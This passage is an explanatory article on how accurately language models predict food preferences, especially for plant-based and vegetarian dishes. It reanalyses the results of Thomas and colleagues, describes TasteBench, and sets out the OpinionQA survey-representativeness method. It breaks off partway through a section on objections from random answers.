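# How well language models predict minority and plant-based food preferences, and the case for diverse human feedback

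## Panels, language models and what counts as a minority taste

Researchers and companies have begun to use language models, which are computer programs built from large amounts of text, to predict which foods people will like instead of asking them. They do this mostly because human tasters are slow and expensive. The predictions may not be equally good for every person or every food. Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025), for instance, found in *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* that models were less accurate when vegetarian dishes were involved. How much that matters depends first on what the model replaces, which in food is usually a panel of tasters.

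### What panels do

A sensory panel is a group of people who taste a product and rate properties such as juiciness, saltiness and overall liking. According to *The Challenge of Measuring Sweet Taste in Food Ingredients and Products*, discrimination tests establish whether products differ, descriptive tests measure how far they differ on a particular characteristic, and affective tests measure how well people like them. A panel's size and training depend on its purpose. It may have 8 members or 200, and for detailed descriptive work they usually train for 10 to 120 hours, learning to use a common vocabulary and give similar intensities similar scores, so that a 7 for saltiness means roughly the same from every taster.

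Tests of liking deliberately use untrained people, because buyers are untrained too. *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs* puts the usual number of participants above 100, and the most common instrument is a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". Organisers screen participants for whether they use the product. This is sensible, but a firm that recruits only people who eat beef burgers excludes vegetarians.

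Many product tests use both trained tasters and consumers. For *Physicochemical, microbial, and sensory characterization of quinoa-based vegan yogurt*, the researchers recruited 12 trained assessors and 80 students, close to the usual numbers (8 to 12 trained assessors and 75 to 100 consumers). The students came from a single university and some were studying gastronomy, so they do not represent yogurt buyers in general. *Application of Sensory Descriptive Analysis and Consumer Studies* points out that neither group alone can show which attributes make people accept a food, though consumers can show which foods they prefer.

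A consumer panel is a group of people whom a firm chooses to represent its buyers. The firm asks them what they like or would buy, with or without a tasting. Panels can be large. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026) reports that the Taste of the Industry tests drew on more than 2,500 consumers across 14 product categories. The tests were run by NECTAR, an initiative that compares plant-based products with the animal products they imitate. In most categories, consumers preferred the animal product.

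Sensory panels cost money, and a firm has to pay again each time it changes the recipe. *Predicting Temporal Liking of Food Pairings from Temporal Dominance of Sensations Data* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of food development cases involved sensory evaluation, and cost was among the most common reasons for leaving out expert tasters. Smaller companies usually cannot afford panels, according to Thomas, Yee and colleagues. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel as the bottleneck in the cycle of designing, making and testing meat substitutes.

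Developers could use a model's predictions to choose which recipes people taste or, more ambitiously, to replace tasting altogether. For example, a developer with ten candidate recipes might have a program rank them and pay people to taste only the top two. Thomas and colleagues had roughly this use in mind in 2025, and they did not expect panels to disappear. *Integrating Cutting-Edge Technologies in Food Sensory and Consumer Science* mentions models that might substitute for human evaluation as well as complement it. An error that does little harm in a first sorting can do much more if no human tastes the product afterwards.

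### How a language model comes to have an answer

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with a very large body of text and a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. The network turns any stretch of text into a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and shifts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. Given "the burger was dry and", the trained model assigns high probability to the sort of word that reviewers tend to write next. Whatever the model can predict about taste comes from what people have written about taste, and people write about some foods more often than others and with different attitudes.

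At this stage the model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore tune it on examples of good answers and then, very often, train it with human feedback. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many such marks to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score higher. They also train newer models on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which include mathematics and code but not whether people will enjoy a lentil loaf.

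A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey or product question in place of a person. The request often includes a persona prompt, which describes the person or group the model should answer as, such as a vegetarian student or a retired farmer who eats meat every day. A researcher can run many of these imagined individuals and count their answers as in a poll, or ask once how a whole group would rate a dish. Thomas, Yee and colleagues used the second method when they had models rate recipes by the expected preferences of American omnivores, people who eat both meat and plants. Strictly speaking, only the first method produces "respondents", but both use a model's output in place of a human answer.

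A language model can sound like a taster without being much use as one. *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* reports that the chatbot gave mainly positive comments on descriptions of hypothetical brownies, even those made with worm meal or fish oil. The paper suggests this may be partly because writing about food tends to use favourable words. That is plausible, but nobody could taste the brownies, so there were no human judgements to compare with the chatbot's comments.

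### Two uses of "human feedback"

Food scientists and AI developers use the term "human feedback" for different activities. When Thomas, Yee and colleagues write that regular human feedback from diverse populations remains critical, their example is a taste test, which provides evidence about a product. If forty vegetarians find a bean burger too salty, the firm changes the burger, not the language model. In human feedback training, people judge a model's answers, usually without tasting any food, and developers use those judgments to change the model.

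The argument for including more kinds of people is therefore two arguments, one about who tastes food and one about who rates chatbot answers. Someone can think that vegetarians should taste the bean burger and doubt that having them rate chatbot answers would improve a prediction about burgers, or hold the reverse view. The two activities overlap somewhat, because developers can use tasting records to train a model that predicts liking. But those records describe how foods taste to people, while chatbot ratings record which of two paragraphs a person preferred.

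### Three senses of "minority preference"

A minority taste can mean the taste of a small group of people, such as vegetarians. Such a group may differ from the public in ways that have little to do with meat. In American survey data from July 2024 to July 2025, YouGov found that 48% of vegans and vegetarians prioritized a healthy menu when choosing a restaurant, compared with 27% of all adults. Vegans and vegetarians were also much less satisfied with quick-service restaurants; their satisfaction score was 15, compared with 32 for the general public.

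A minority taste can also be anyone's taste in a less common kind of food. A meat-eater judging a bean burger belongs to the majority, and only the food is unusual. This sense covers far more people than the first. In the German food ministry's yearly survey, *Deutschland, wie es isst* (BMLEH, 2025), half of respondents had bought plant-based alternatives to animal products at least once, while only 9% called themselves vegetarian or vegan. Even if all of that 9% had bought such products, they would make up less than a fifth of the buyers. NECTAR's tasters in the data that Thomas, Yee and colleagues used were omnivores, so their ratings of plant-based products concern an unusual food but include no vegetarians' opinions.

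Finally, a minority taste can be the less common opinion within a group, such as that of meat-eaters who prefer the bean burger or vegetarians who dislike it. In the YouGov figures, 48% of vegans and vegetarians put a healthy menu at or near the top of their concerns, so a slight majority did not, and more of them (54%) cited value for money. Disagreement of this sort is normal in tasting. Thomas and colleagues (2026) measured it across more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods and found a Krippendorff's alpha of .077, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means about as much agreement as chance would produce. Yet the panel's combined rankings were fairly stable, with a reliability of .825 when the researchers compared one half of the panel with the other. A panel can therefore produce a dependable average even though its members hardly agree, and a model that matched that average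 perfectly would still be a poor guide to an individual's taste.

### How many vegetarians there are

The latest American count is *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026), for which The Harris Poll surveyed 2,096 adults in January 2026. Five per cent said that they never eat meat, fish, seafood or poultry. This includes the 3% who also never eat dairy or eggs, whom the survey counts as vegan. Mangels and her colleagues chose the word "never" deliberately and warn that it may give lower figures than asking people whether they consider themselves vegetarian.

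It is hard to tell from the polls whether it does so. Gallup's *In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan* uses a question about identity, asked in July 2023, and its figures are much the same. *How Many Vegetarians and Vegans Are There in the United States?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2025) reports that when YouGov put the "never" question to 2,199 adults in the summer of 2025, 3% were vegetarian, including 1% who were vegan. The margin of error was about one point in that poll and 2.5 points in the Harris one, so the step from 3% to 5% is no evidence that vegetarianism grew.

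The gap between what people call themselves and what they eat is much larger. *The Aspirational Plate* (Hankins et al., 2026), a review for the research organisation Faunalytics, covers 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries. According to a summary by JLRiedi (2026), 3.24% of people in North America said they were vegetarian, but 0.75% abstained from meat. If all the abstainers also call themselves vegetarian, about three in four self-described vegetarians eat some meat. A firm that recruits panellists by asking whether they are vegetarian would then get mostly people who eat some meat. They may be suitable for testing a new veggie burger but not for a question about strict avoidance.

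Germany's figures are higher. The food ministry's 2025 report gives 7% vegetarian and 2% vegan, from a survey of 1,000 people aged 14 and over (sample size from a 2026 government answer to the Bundestag, the German parliament). *Zielgerichtete Ernährungskommunikation* (2026), from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), gives 7% and 1%. Age matters more than the choice of survey here. In the ministry's data, 20% of those under 30 were vegetarian or vegan, against 6% of those aged 45 and over. The answer options can matter too. In Britain, YouGov offers "pescetarian" for people who eat fish but no meat, and "flexitarian" for those who are mainly vegetarian (Our World in Data, *What share of people say they are vegetarian, vegan, or flexitarian?*, 2022). Someone who occasionally eats fish, and would have ticked "vegetarian" on a shorter list, can choose another label. A minority taste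 in one country may also be a very large market in another. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, one in five people in India identified as vegetarian.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 are vegetarian, the same 5% share as in the Harris poll. Given a choice between a beef burger and a bean burger, every meat-eater would choose the beef and every vegetarian the bean. A model that predicts the typical meat-eater's choice for everyone is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but wrong about every vegetarian.

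Subgroup error is the difference between a model's prediction for one group and that group's actual answers. The model here predicts that 0% of vegetarians will choose the bean burger, but 100% do, so its error for them is 100 percentage points. Its error for meat-eaters is zero. Across the whole population, it predicts that 0% will choose the bean burger when 5% do, and a market researcher might well consider that 5-point error acceptable.

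Real meat-eaters are not unanimous. If 30% of them, or 285 people, prefer the bean burger, the same model is now right 665 times out of 1,000. Of its 335 mistakes, only 50, about 15%, concern vegetarians, and the rest concern meat-eaters who prefer the bean burger. A developer who only wanted fewer mistakes would start with the meat-eaters, and could improve the overall score considerably while the model remained wrong about all 50 vegetarians.

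Researchers often report pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs of dishes in which the model picks the one people preferred. Guessing scores 50%. "People" usually means the average of whoever did the rating. Suppose the model sees 20 pairs and picks the whole population's favourite each time, scoring 100%. If vegetarians prefer the other dish in 8 of those pairs, the same answers score 12 out of 20, or 60%, against vegetarians' preferences. Filling the test with vegetarian dishes would not by itself reveal this gap. If omnivores supply all the ratings, the test measures how well the model predicts omnivores' opinions of vegetarian food, and its error for vegetarians remains unknown.

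## The case that language models misjudge plant-based food

Thomas and colleagues presented their case in a 2025 paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In its strongest form, the case is that a language model guessing which of two recipes people prefer does fairly well when neither is vegetarian, no better than chance when one is, and worse than chance when both are. The model, the website and the wording of the question stay the same, so a poor model or a badly worded question cannot explain the drop. When a vegetarian dish competes with a meat dish, the models also pick the meat more often than people do, which the paper calls an omnivore bias. Because these errors favor meat, repeating the question does not average them out. They would do the most harm to developers of plant-based food, who have the best reason to want a cheaper substitute for a tasting. Thomas and colleagues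 therefore conclude that diverse people must continue to taste the food.

Two experiments bear on whether language models misjudge plant-based food. One used meat substitutes that people had tasted, and the other used recipes that people had rated online. A third, in which people ordered from a hypothetical restaurant's menu, is more relevant to decisions than to accuracy. The first two used the same six models, all from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI. The researchers gave the models no worked examples and did little to refine the prompts.

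### Meat substitutes that people had tasted

The tasting records came from NECTAR, which had run blind tests at a research centre in Chicago between June and August 2023. They contain 5,516 evaluations of 47 products in five categories: burgers, hot dogs, bacon, chicken nuggets and chicken tenders. One product in each category was ordinary meat, one burger mixed beef with mushroom, and the other 41 products were plant-based. NECTAR collected at least 100 evaluations of each product from untrained American omnivores, who ate one product at a time. It included only plant-based products that imitate meat and left out veggie burgers made from whole plants, such as traditional bean burgers.

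Thomas and colleagues used seven of the 21 attributes that tasters had rated, including overall liking, meatiness and saltiness. Within each category, they found pairs of plant-based products whose average ratings differed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.05 in a t-test), for a total of 495 pairs. For each pair, they gave the model both products' ingredient lists and nutrition labels and asked it which product 100 omnivores would rank higher in a blind tasting.

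For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule that uses simple arithmetic on each nutrient's share of a serving. The product with the higher share of fat counts as greasier and juicier, the one with more protein as meatier, the one with more sugar as sweeter, and the one with more sodium as saltier. For overall liking and willingness to buy, the rule averages fat and sodium, on the grounds that people tend to enjoy both.

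| | All 495 pairs | Overall liking (85 pairs) | Willingness to buy (82 pairs) | Meatiness (61 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 64% | 64% | 54% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 60% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 51% | 43% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 41% | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 38% | 37% | 51% |
| Nutrition rule | 67% | 73% | 61% | 48% |

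The rule beat the best model by three points, or about 15 pairs out of 495. That margin is too small to prove the rule better, particularly since the pairs reuse the same 41 products. Still, the models did no better than the rule even though they had ingredient lists as well as the nutrition labels it used. On overall liking, which probably matters most to a developer, the rule was nine points ahead of o1-preview, and no model did significantly better than guessing after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The models were helpful mainly in predicting meatiness, which the protein rule could not do.

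Some of the scores are very low. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about willingness to buy in 29% of pairs, so doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been right 71% of the time. This may be because much food writing recommends less fat and salt, whereas people in a blind tasting like both. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

As might be expected, o1-preview did better where the tasters' ratings were furthest apart. In the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in overall liking, it got 17 of 21 right (81%), but the rule got 18 right (86%).

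The first experiment found that the models of 2024 were poor at predicting how a meat substitute would taste, which supports the advice to keep tasting. But all 495 pairs compared one plant-based product with another, so the experiment cannot support the claim that models misjudge plant-based food in particular. It may be just as hard for anyone to predict how a beef burger will taste from its label.

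The same paper also contains a result that favours the models, from a task in which people had already tasted and described the food. Thomas and colleagues gave o1-preview the tasters' scores and comments for 30 plant-based products and asked it to plan experiments that would improve them. Food scientists did the same, then compared a colleague's plan with the model's without knowing which was which. They estimated that working with the model would save 45% of their time on average, against 22% for the colleague, and they found the model's suggestions more specific. Nobody made the improved products, so whether they would have tasted better is unknown.

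### Recipes that people had rated

The second experiment does compare vegetarian food with other food. It used about 520,000 recipes and 1.4 million reviews from the recipe website Food.com. The researchers picked 500 pairs of meals that shared many ingredients but had clearly different average ratings, again according to a t-test. The model read both recipes in each pair and predicted which one "people" would prefer.

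| | All 500 pairs | Neither vegetarian (346) | One vegetarian (130) | Both vegetarian (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 70.8% | 50.8% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2% | 67.3% | 56.2% | 41.7% |
| o1-preview | 59.6% | 65.3% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.6% | 63.9% | 42.3% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.6% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8% | 50.6% | 43.1% | 33.3% |

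Thomas and colleagues published the percentages without the number of pairs in each column, but a reader can work them out because only certain fractions give those percentages. For example, scores of 37.5%, 41.67% and 29.17% correspond to 9, 10 and 7 correct answers out of 24. The other two columns likewise fit 346 and 130 pairs, and with these counts, every model's correct answers add up to its published total. GPT-4o got 245, 66 and 9 pairs right, for a total of 320, or 64% of 500.

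The most striking figure in the table is also the least certain. GPT-4o was right about 9 of the 24 all-vegetarian pairs, and three more right answers would have brought it to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 21% to 57%. The paper reports that accuracy was worst on all-vegetarian pairs across all the models, but o1-preview did slightly better on them than on the mixed pairs.

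The drop remains when all 154 pairs with at least one vegetarian dish are combined. GPT-4o scored 49% on these pairs, compared with 71% on the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40% and 64%, o1-preview 47% and 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54% and 67%, and Llama 41% and 55%. Chance is a poor explanation for differences this large in samples of this size. Only Gemini's drop, from 51% to 42%, is small enough to leave real doubt, and its accuracy was already low on the other pairs. However, the six results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 154 questions and anything peculiar about those questions would have affected all of them.

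The drop in accuracy on vegetarian pairs is unlikely to be due to closer ratings, which would make those pairs harder for any judge. The paper does not break down the rating gaps by type of pair, but it does report accuracy by size of gap. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 62% in the group of pairs with the smallest gaps to 65%, 68% and 71% in the next three. Even if every vegetarian pair had been in the smallest-gap group, GPT-4o would probably have scored about 62% on them, not 49%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell slightly over the first three groups as the gaps grew.

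Thomas and colleagues also use these four groups to report that accuracy rose to 85% in the top quartile of rating gaps, which they treat as evidence that models can make coarse predictions even if they fail at fine ones. A quartile of 500 pairs should contain 125, but the published percentages fit groups of 284, 147, 62 and 7, and the 85% is six right answers out of seven. Perhaps someone divided the range of gaps into four equal widths instead of dividing the pairs into four equal groups. The paper mentions GPT-4o just before giving the 85% figure, but GPT-4o got five of the seven right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo got six. In the top two groups combined (69 pairs), GPT-4o scored 68% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%. GPT-4o may have done slightly better on larger gaps, but the recipes provide no good evidence that the models were reliable about large differences.

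The models may also have recalled reviews instead of predicting preferences, since Food.com is public and its recipes and reviews could have been in their training data. The researchers therefore collected another 58 pairs from the website Epicurious, using recipes published behind a paywall after all six models were released. Llama scored 74% on these, o1-preview 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57%, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55% each, and Gemini 41%. The six models averaged 59%, against 57% on the original pairs, so memory alone probably does not explain their performance. But the order of the models changed almost completely. Llama rose from near the bottom to the top, and GPT-4o, the best on Food.com, fell to within a few points of chance. With only 58 pairs, a score can easily be off by a dozen points in either direction. The paper gives no separate results for the vegetarian recipes among the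 58, so its central finding rests on Food.com alone.

### Whether the models favour meat

Omnivore bias can only show up in the mixed pairs, where a model chooses between a meat dish and a vegetarian one. The evidence for it is that all six models scored lower when people preferred the vegetarian dish. GPT-4o scored 53.7% in those cases and 66.0% when people preferred the meat dish, while Gemini's gap was only three points. A model that tends to predict meat will be right more often when people choose it, so this looks like the pattern a bias would produce.

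The two columns cannot be a division of the 130 mixed pairs, however. GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs was 50.8%, so the columns would have to average 50.8%, but both are higher. o1-preview, Llama and Gemini also have higher accuracy in both columns than on the mixed pairs. The percentages do fit a division of all 500 pairs, with 82 in the first column and 418 in the second. GPT-4o's correct answers are then 44 and 276, which add up to 320, the same total as before. The totals also match for the other five models.

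The researchers probably sorted every pair by whether the winning dish was vegetarian, though this is an assumption. The 82 would then include the 24 all-vegetarian pairs, which a vegetarian dish was bound to win, and 58 mixed pairs. The 418 would include the 346 pairs with no vegetarian dish and the other 72 mixed pairs. The second column would then consist mostly of pairs on which the models score higher anyway, so it would look better than the first even if no model were biased.

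Subtracting the other pairs gives the results for the mixed ones. GPT-4o had 44 right answers in the first column, 9 of them from all-vegetarian pairs. That leaves 35 right answers in 58 mixed pairs, or 60%. It had 276 in the second column, 245 of them from pairs with no vegetarian dish, which leaves 31 out of 72, or 43%. So GPT-4o was right more often when the vegetarian dish won, the reverse of the published pattern. The table gives the same calculation for all six models and shows how often each picked the vegetarian dish. On this assumption, the vegetarian dish was rated higher in 58 of the 130 mixed pairs, or 45%.

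| | Right when the vegetarian dish won (58 pairs) | Right when it lost (72 pairs) | Picked the vegetarian dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 65% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 40% | 53% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 43% | 58% |

Of the six models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the vegetarian dish less often than the ratings justified, as the claim requires. The other five picked it more often. These results don't establish a vegetarian bias, because the differences for o1-preview and GPT-3.5 Turbo are trivial, and even those for GPT-4o and Claude are only about large enough to take seriously. With six models, one or two differences of that size would not be very surprising by chance.

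The assumption might be wrong. Suppose that the first column contained 82 mixed pairs and the second contained everything else. People would then have preferred the vegetarian dish in 63% of the mixed pairs, and all six models would have picked it less often, from 36% for Claude to 54% for GPT-4o. By definition that is an omnivore bias. But choosing at random would show the same bias, since it would pick the vegetarian dish 50% of the time, and four of the six models were at 50% or above. This reading is also the less likely of the two, because the column for pairs in which people preferred the non-vegetarian dish would have to include 24 pairs without one.

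Either way, the published figures do not show that language models in general favour meat, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably did in this experiment. The paper's entry in the conference proceedings (Thomas et al., 2025) carries no correction. Anyone with the individual answers could settle the matter in a few minutes by counting the mixed pairs that each kind of dish won.

A better test would use foods that the same people had tasted in both meat and plant-based versions. *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats* (van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) describes a later and larger round of NECTAR tastings, in which 2,684 people in San Francisco and New York tried 121 plant-based products and 14 ordinary meat products between November 2024 and January 2025. The meat had the highest average rating for overall liking in all 14 categories. A model that always picked the meat would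 have been right about every average, so it would be odd to call it biased for doing so.

If models are biased, the bias would have to appear in the proportions of people they predict will prefer each product. In the closest category, unbreaded chicken fillet, 103 people tasted both the chicken and the best plant-based version. Forty per cent rated the chicken higher, 32% rated the plant-based fillet higher and 28% gave them the same score. A model that predicted that 90% would prefer the chicken would identify the higher-rated product but greatly overestimate how many people preferred it. For bacon, the best plant-based product scored two points lower than the meat on a seven-point scale, so a confident prediction in favour of the meat would be reasonable. Asking models to predict these proportions would test for omnivore bias directly, whereas counting right and wrong picks tests for it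 only roughly.

### Whose tastes the experiments measured

Neither experiment measured vegetarians' tastes. In the first, all the tasters were omnivores, and the model was prompted for omnivores' opinions. In the later NECTAR round of meat tastings, van den Bedem and colleagues excluded vegetarians and vegans so that every participant could compare the products with meat. About a quarter of the participants called themselves flexitarian and the rest omnivore, which makes them the right people to ask for a company that wants meat-eaters to switch.

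It is harder to know whose opinions the recipe ratings reflect. They come from people who chose to cook a dish and review it, and the experiment did not sort reviewers by diet. One Food.com recipe reproduced in the paper is for tofu and vegetable kebabs. The people who rated it presumably already wanted tofu kebabs, and some may well have been vegetarians, while a recipe for pork ribs would attract a different set of cooks.

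This matters for the mixed pairs and may be the most serious objection to the recipe experiment. If the kebabs have a higher rating than the ribs, the people who made kebabs were more pleased with them than the people who made ribs were with theirs. It does not follow that people in general would choose the kebabs if offered both. The prompt asked which recipe people would prefer, so a model could reasonably take it to mean people in general, answer correctly, and still be marked wrong. This is less of a problem for pairs in which neither dish is vegetarian, because the two audiences are more alike. Some of the drop on mixed pairs could therefore come from a mismatch between the question and the ratings rather than from what the models know about vegetarian food. However, the all-vegetarian pairs should also have fairly similar audiences, and five of the six models scored even lower on those,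 though with only 24 such pairs this is weak evidence.

Thomas and colleagues connect their result with work by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that language models reflect the survey opinions of some social groups better than those of others. The connection is only an analogy, because the survey work concerns less common groups of people, while the recipe experiment concerns a less common kind of food, regardless of who eats it. A model could be bad at ranking two lentil soups by their website ratings and still correctly predict that vegetarians will refuse ribs. The reverse is also possible. Neither experiment measures a model's error for vegetarians as a subgroup.

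The first experiment gives reasonable grounds for having someone taste a new plant-based product before it goes on sale, because the best model was wrong about a third of the time and did no better than a rule about fat and salt. Recruiting tasters from diverse populations may also be good advice, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### Newer models

These findings all come from models that are at least two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since. The closest thing to a retest is the TasteBench benchmark, for which Thomas and colleagues tested two much newer models on 935 pairs of plant-based products in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 65.4% of the pairs correctly, and Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, judged 63.0% correctly.

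The TasteBench score is similar to the 64% that o1-preview scored in the 2025 experiment, but the tasks are too different for the two scores to show how much models have improved. TasteBench is harder in one respect, because it includes every pair of products within a category, however close their ratings, whereas the 2025 experiment used only pairs that tasters rated clearly differently. In TasteBench, models also judge which product is more similar to the animal original, not which one people like more, and they receive photographs as well as ingredients and nutrition labels.

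The benchmark does supply something that the earlier experiment lacked, which is a human score to compare with. Thomas and colleagues took each member of the tasting panel and checked how well that person's own ratings predicted the average of everyone else's. The median taster was right about 65.0% of pairs. Since even half a panel can only predict the other half's ranking with an accuracy of 82.5%, a score in the sixties is less feeble than it sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tasting anything, predicted the panel roughly as well as one ordinary person who had eaten the food. When the researchers combined its answers with a small statistical model that they had trained on the tasting data, accuracy rose to 68.3%, which is about what two tasters would achieve. (The single taster judged only the pairs that he or she had eaten, and on that kind of pair the combination scored 66.1%.)

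Simple methods also no longer outperform the language model. In 2026 the researchers ranked products by how closely their nutrition, chemical composition and appearance resembled those of the animal products they imitate. This was right only 57% of the time, and the language model did much better. The method differs from the 2025 rule, which predicted liking from fat and salt, but both are simple alternatives to a language model.

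Memory of specific products does not seem to be the reason. Gemini named a specific product in its reasoning for about 12% of pairs, which suggests that it had recognised the ingredient list, but it was no more accurate on those pairs. In a separate check, the researchers prevented the model from using brand information, and accuracy changed by half a percentage point.

The usefulness of such accuracy depends on how a developer applies it. *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, reports that one of the small statistical models ranked the tasters' favourite product in its top three in 67% of categories, compared with about 36% for a random choice. It describes the aim as narrowing the field before a tasting. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own ranked the tasters' favourite in its top three in 58% of categories and first in 27%. A developer who sent only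 Gemini's top three to the tasters would have left out the best product in roughly two categories out of five.

None of this retests the claim that models do worse with vegetarian food. Like the first experiment of 2025, TasteBench compares plant-based products only with one another, so it can't show whether models do worse on them than on meat products. It also doesn't include recipes. The gap GPT-4o showed on Food.com, 71% versus 49%, may have grown, shrunk or disappeared in current models.

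One advantage of the newer data is that the 2,183 people who tasted the benchmark's 94 dairy-free products included vegetarians, whereas the tasters in the meat tests did not. But Thomas and colleagues averaged all the tasters' ratings together, and their prompt asked the models what omnivores would think of the dairy-free products, as it did for the meat ones. If the 2,183 include enough vegetarians, scoring the models against the vegetarians' ratings alone would provide the measurement missing from both earlier experiments.

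## Whose opinions language models reflect, and whether the measured gaps are real

Neither food experiment measured how accurately models predict vegetarians' answers, so the nearest evidence on subgroup error comes from opinion surveys. These surveys ask about food far less often than about guns and religion, but they record who gave each answer. The best-known comparison of models with such surveys is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which Thomas and colleagues cite. The models it tested matched several groups poorly, including people over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner objected in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that a program answering at random would produce much the same gaps. Their objection is strong for most models of that time. Newer models lean in recognisable directions, but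 the groups they match worst vary between studies.

### How OpinionQA works

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew collects each respondent's age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could work out how the public as a whole and 60 groups within it had answered each question. One of the polls covered food issues, but vegetarians are not among the 60 groups.

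The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt contained a question, its options labelled with letters, and the word "Answer". Instead of letting the model write a reply, the researchers read off the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose that the letters A to D get 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and that the other 40% goes to words that are not answers at all. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the model's answers are 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. The prompts did not describe any person, so these are the model's default answers. (Describing a group in the prompt brought most models somewhat closer to it but left the differences between groups in place.)

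To compare a model's answers with a group's, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability one would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one set of answers into the other. This takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". A model's representativeness for a group is then

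average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, leaving out "refused". Since N − 1 is the largest distance possible, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match.

For example, suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, while a model's split 99%, 1%, 0% and 0%. Turning the group's distribution into the model's requires moving 49 percentage points from the second option to the first, 20 from the third to the second, and 5 from the fourth to the third. The total is 74 points, a distance of 0.74, so the score is 1 − 0.74/3, or about 0.753.

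A model that answers at random gives each option 25%. In that case 25, 30 and 20 points have to cross the same three boundaries, so the distance is 0.75 and the score is 0.750. That is within about three thousandths of the score for the model that picked out the group's favourite answer but wildly exaggerated its popularity. On a single question, at least, the score can't be used to distinguish a model that exaggerates a group's opinion from one that has no information about the group.

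Random answers also score at least 0.5. They score exactly 0.5 when the whole group chooses the option at one end of the scale, and more for any other group. Even a representativeness of 0.7 or 0.8 can therefore mean very little.

### What the models' answers resembled

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. For most models, the mismatch with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it compares a single respondent with groups of people. In the example above, a single member of the group who chose the most popular option would also score only 0.750. The finding is a good reason not to use one model's default answers to represent a population, but one person's answers would not represent it either.

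The base models, which were trained only to continue text, were closest in opinion to political moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closest to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the people who rated the models' answers, as described by OpenAI. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models' pattern, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

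These leanings varied by topic. Even the two OpenAI models that looked generally liberal were closest to conservatives on religion. The researchers measured how often the group a model matched best overall was also the one it matched best on a particular topic, and the results were fairly low for all the models.

The most recent OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would. Santurkar and colleagues compared the model's answers with an exaggerated version of each group, in which nearly everyone chooses the group's most popular option. They closely resembled those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. An analyst who looked only at the model's most likely answer to each question would have called it highly representative of Democrats,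 even though Democrats disagree with one another on many questions.

### The objection from random answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the same method to 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, income, employment and health insurance. The researchers put them to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

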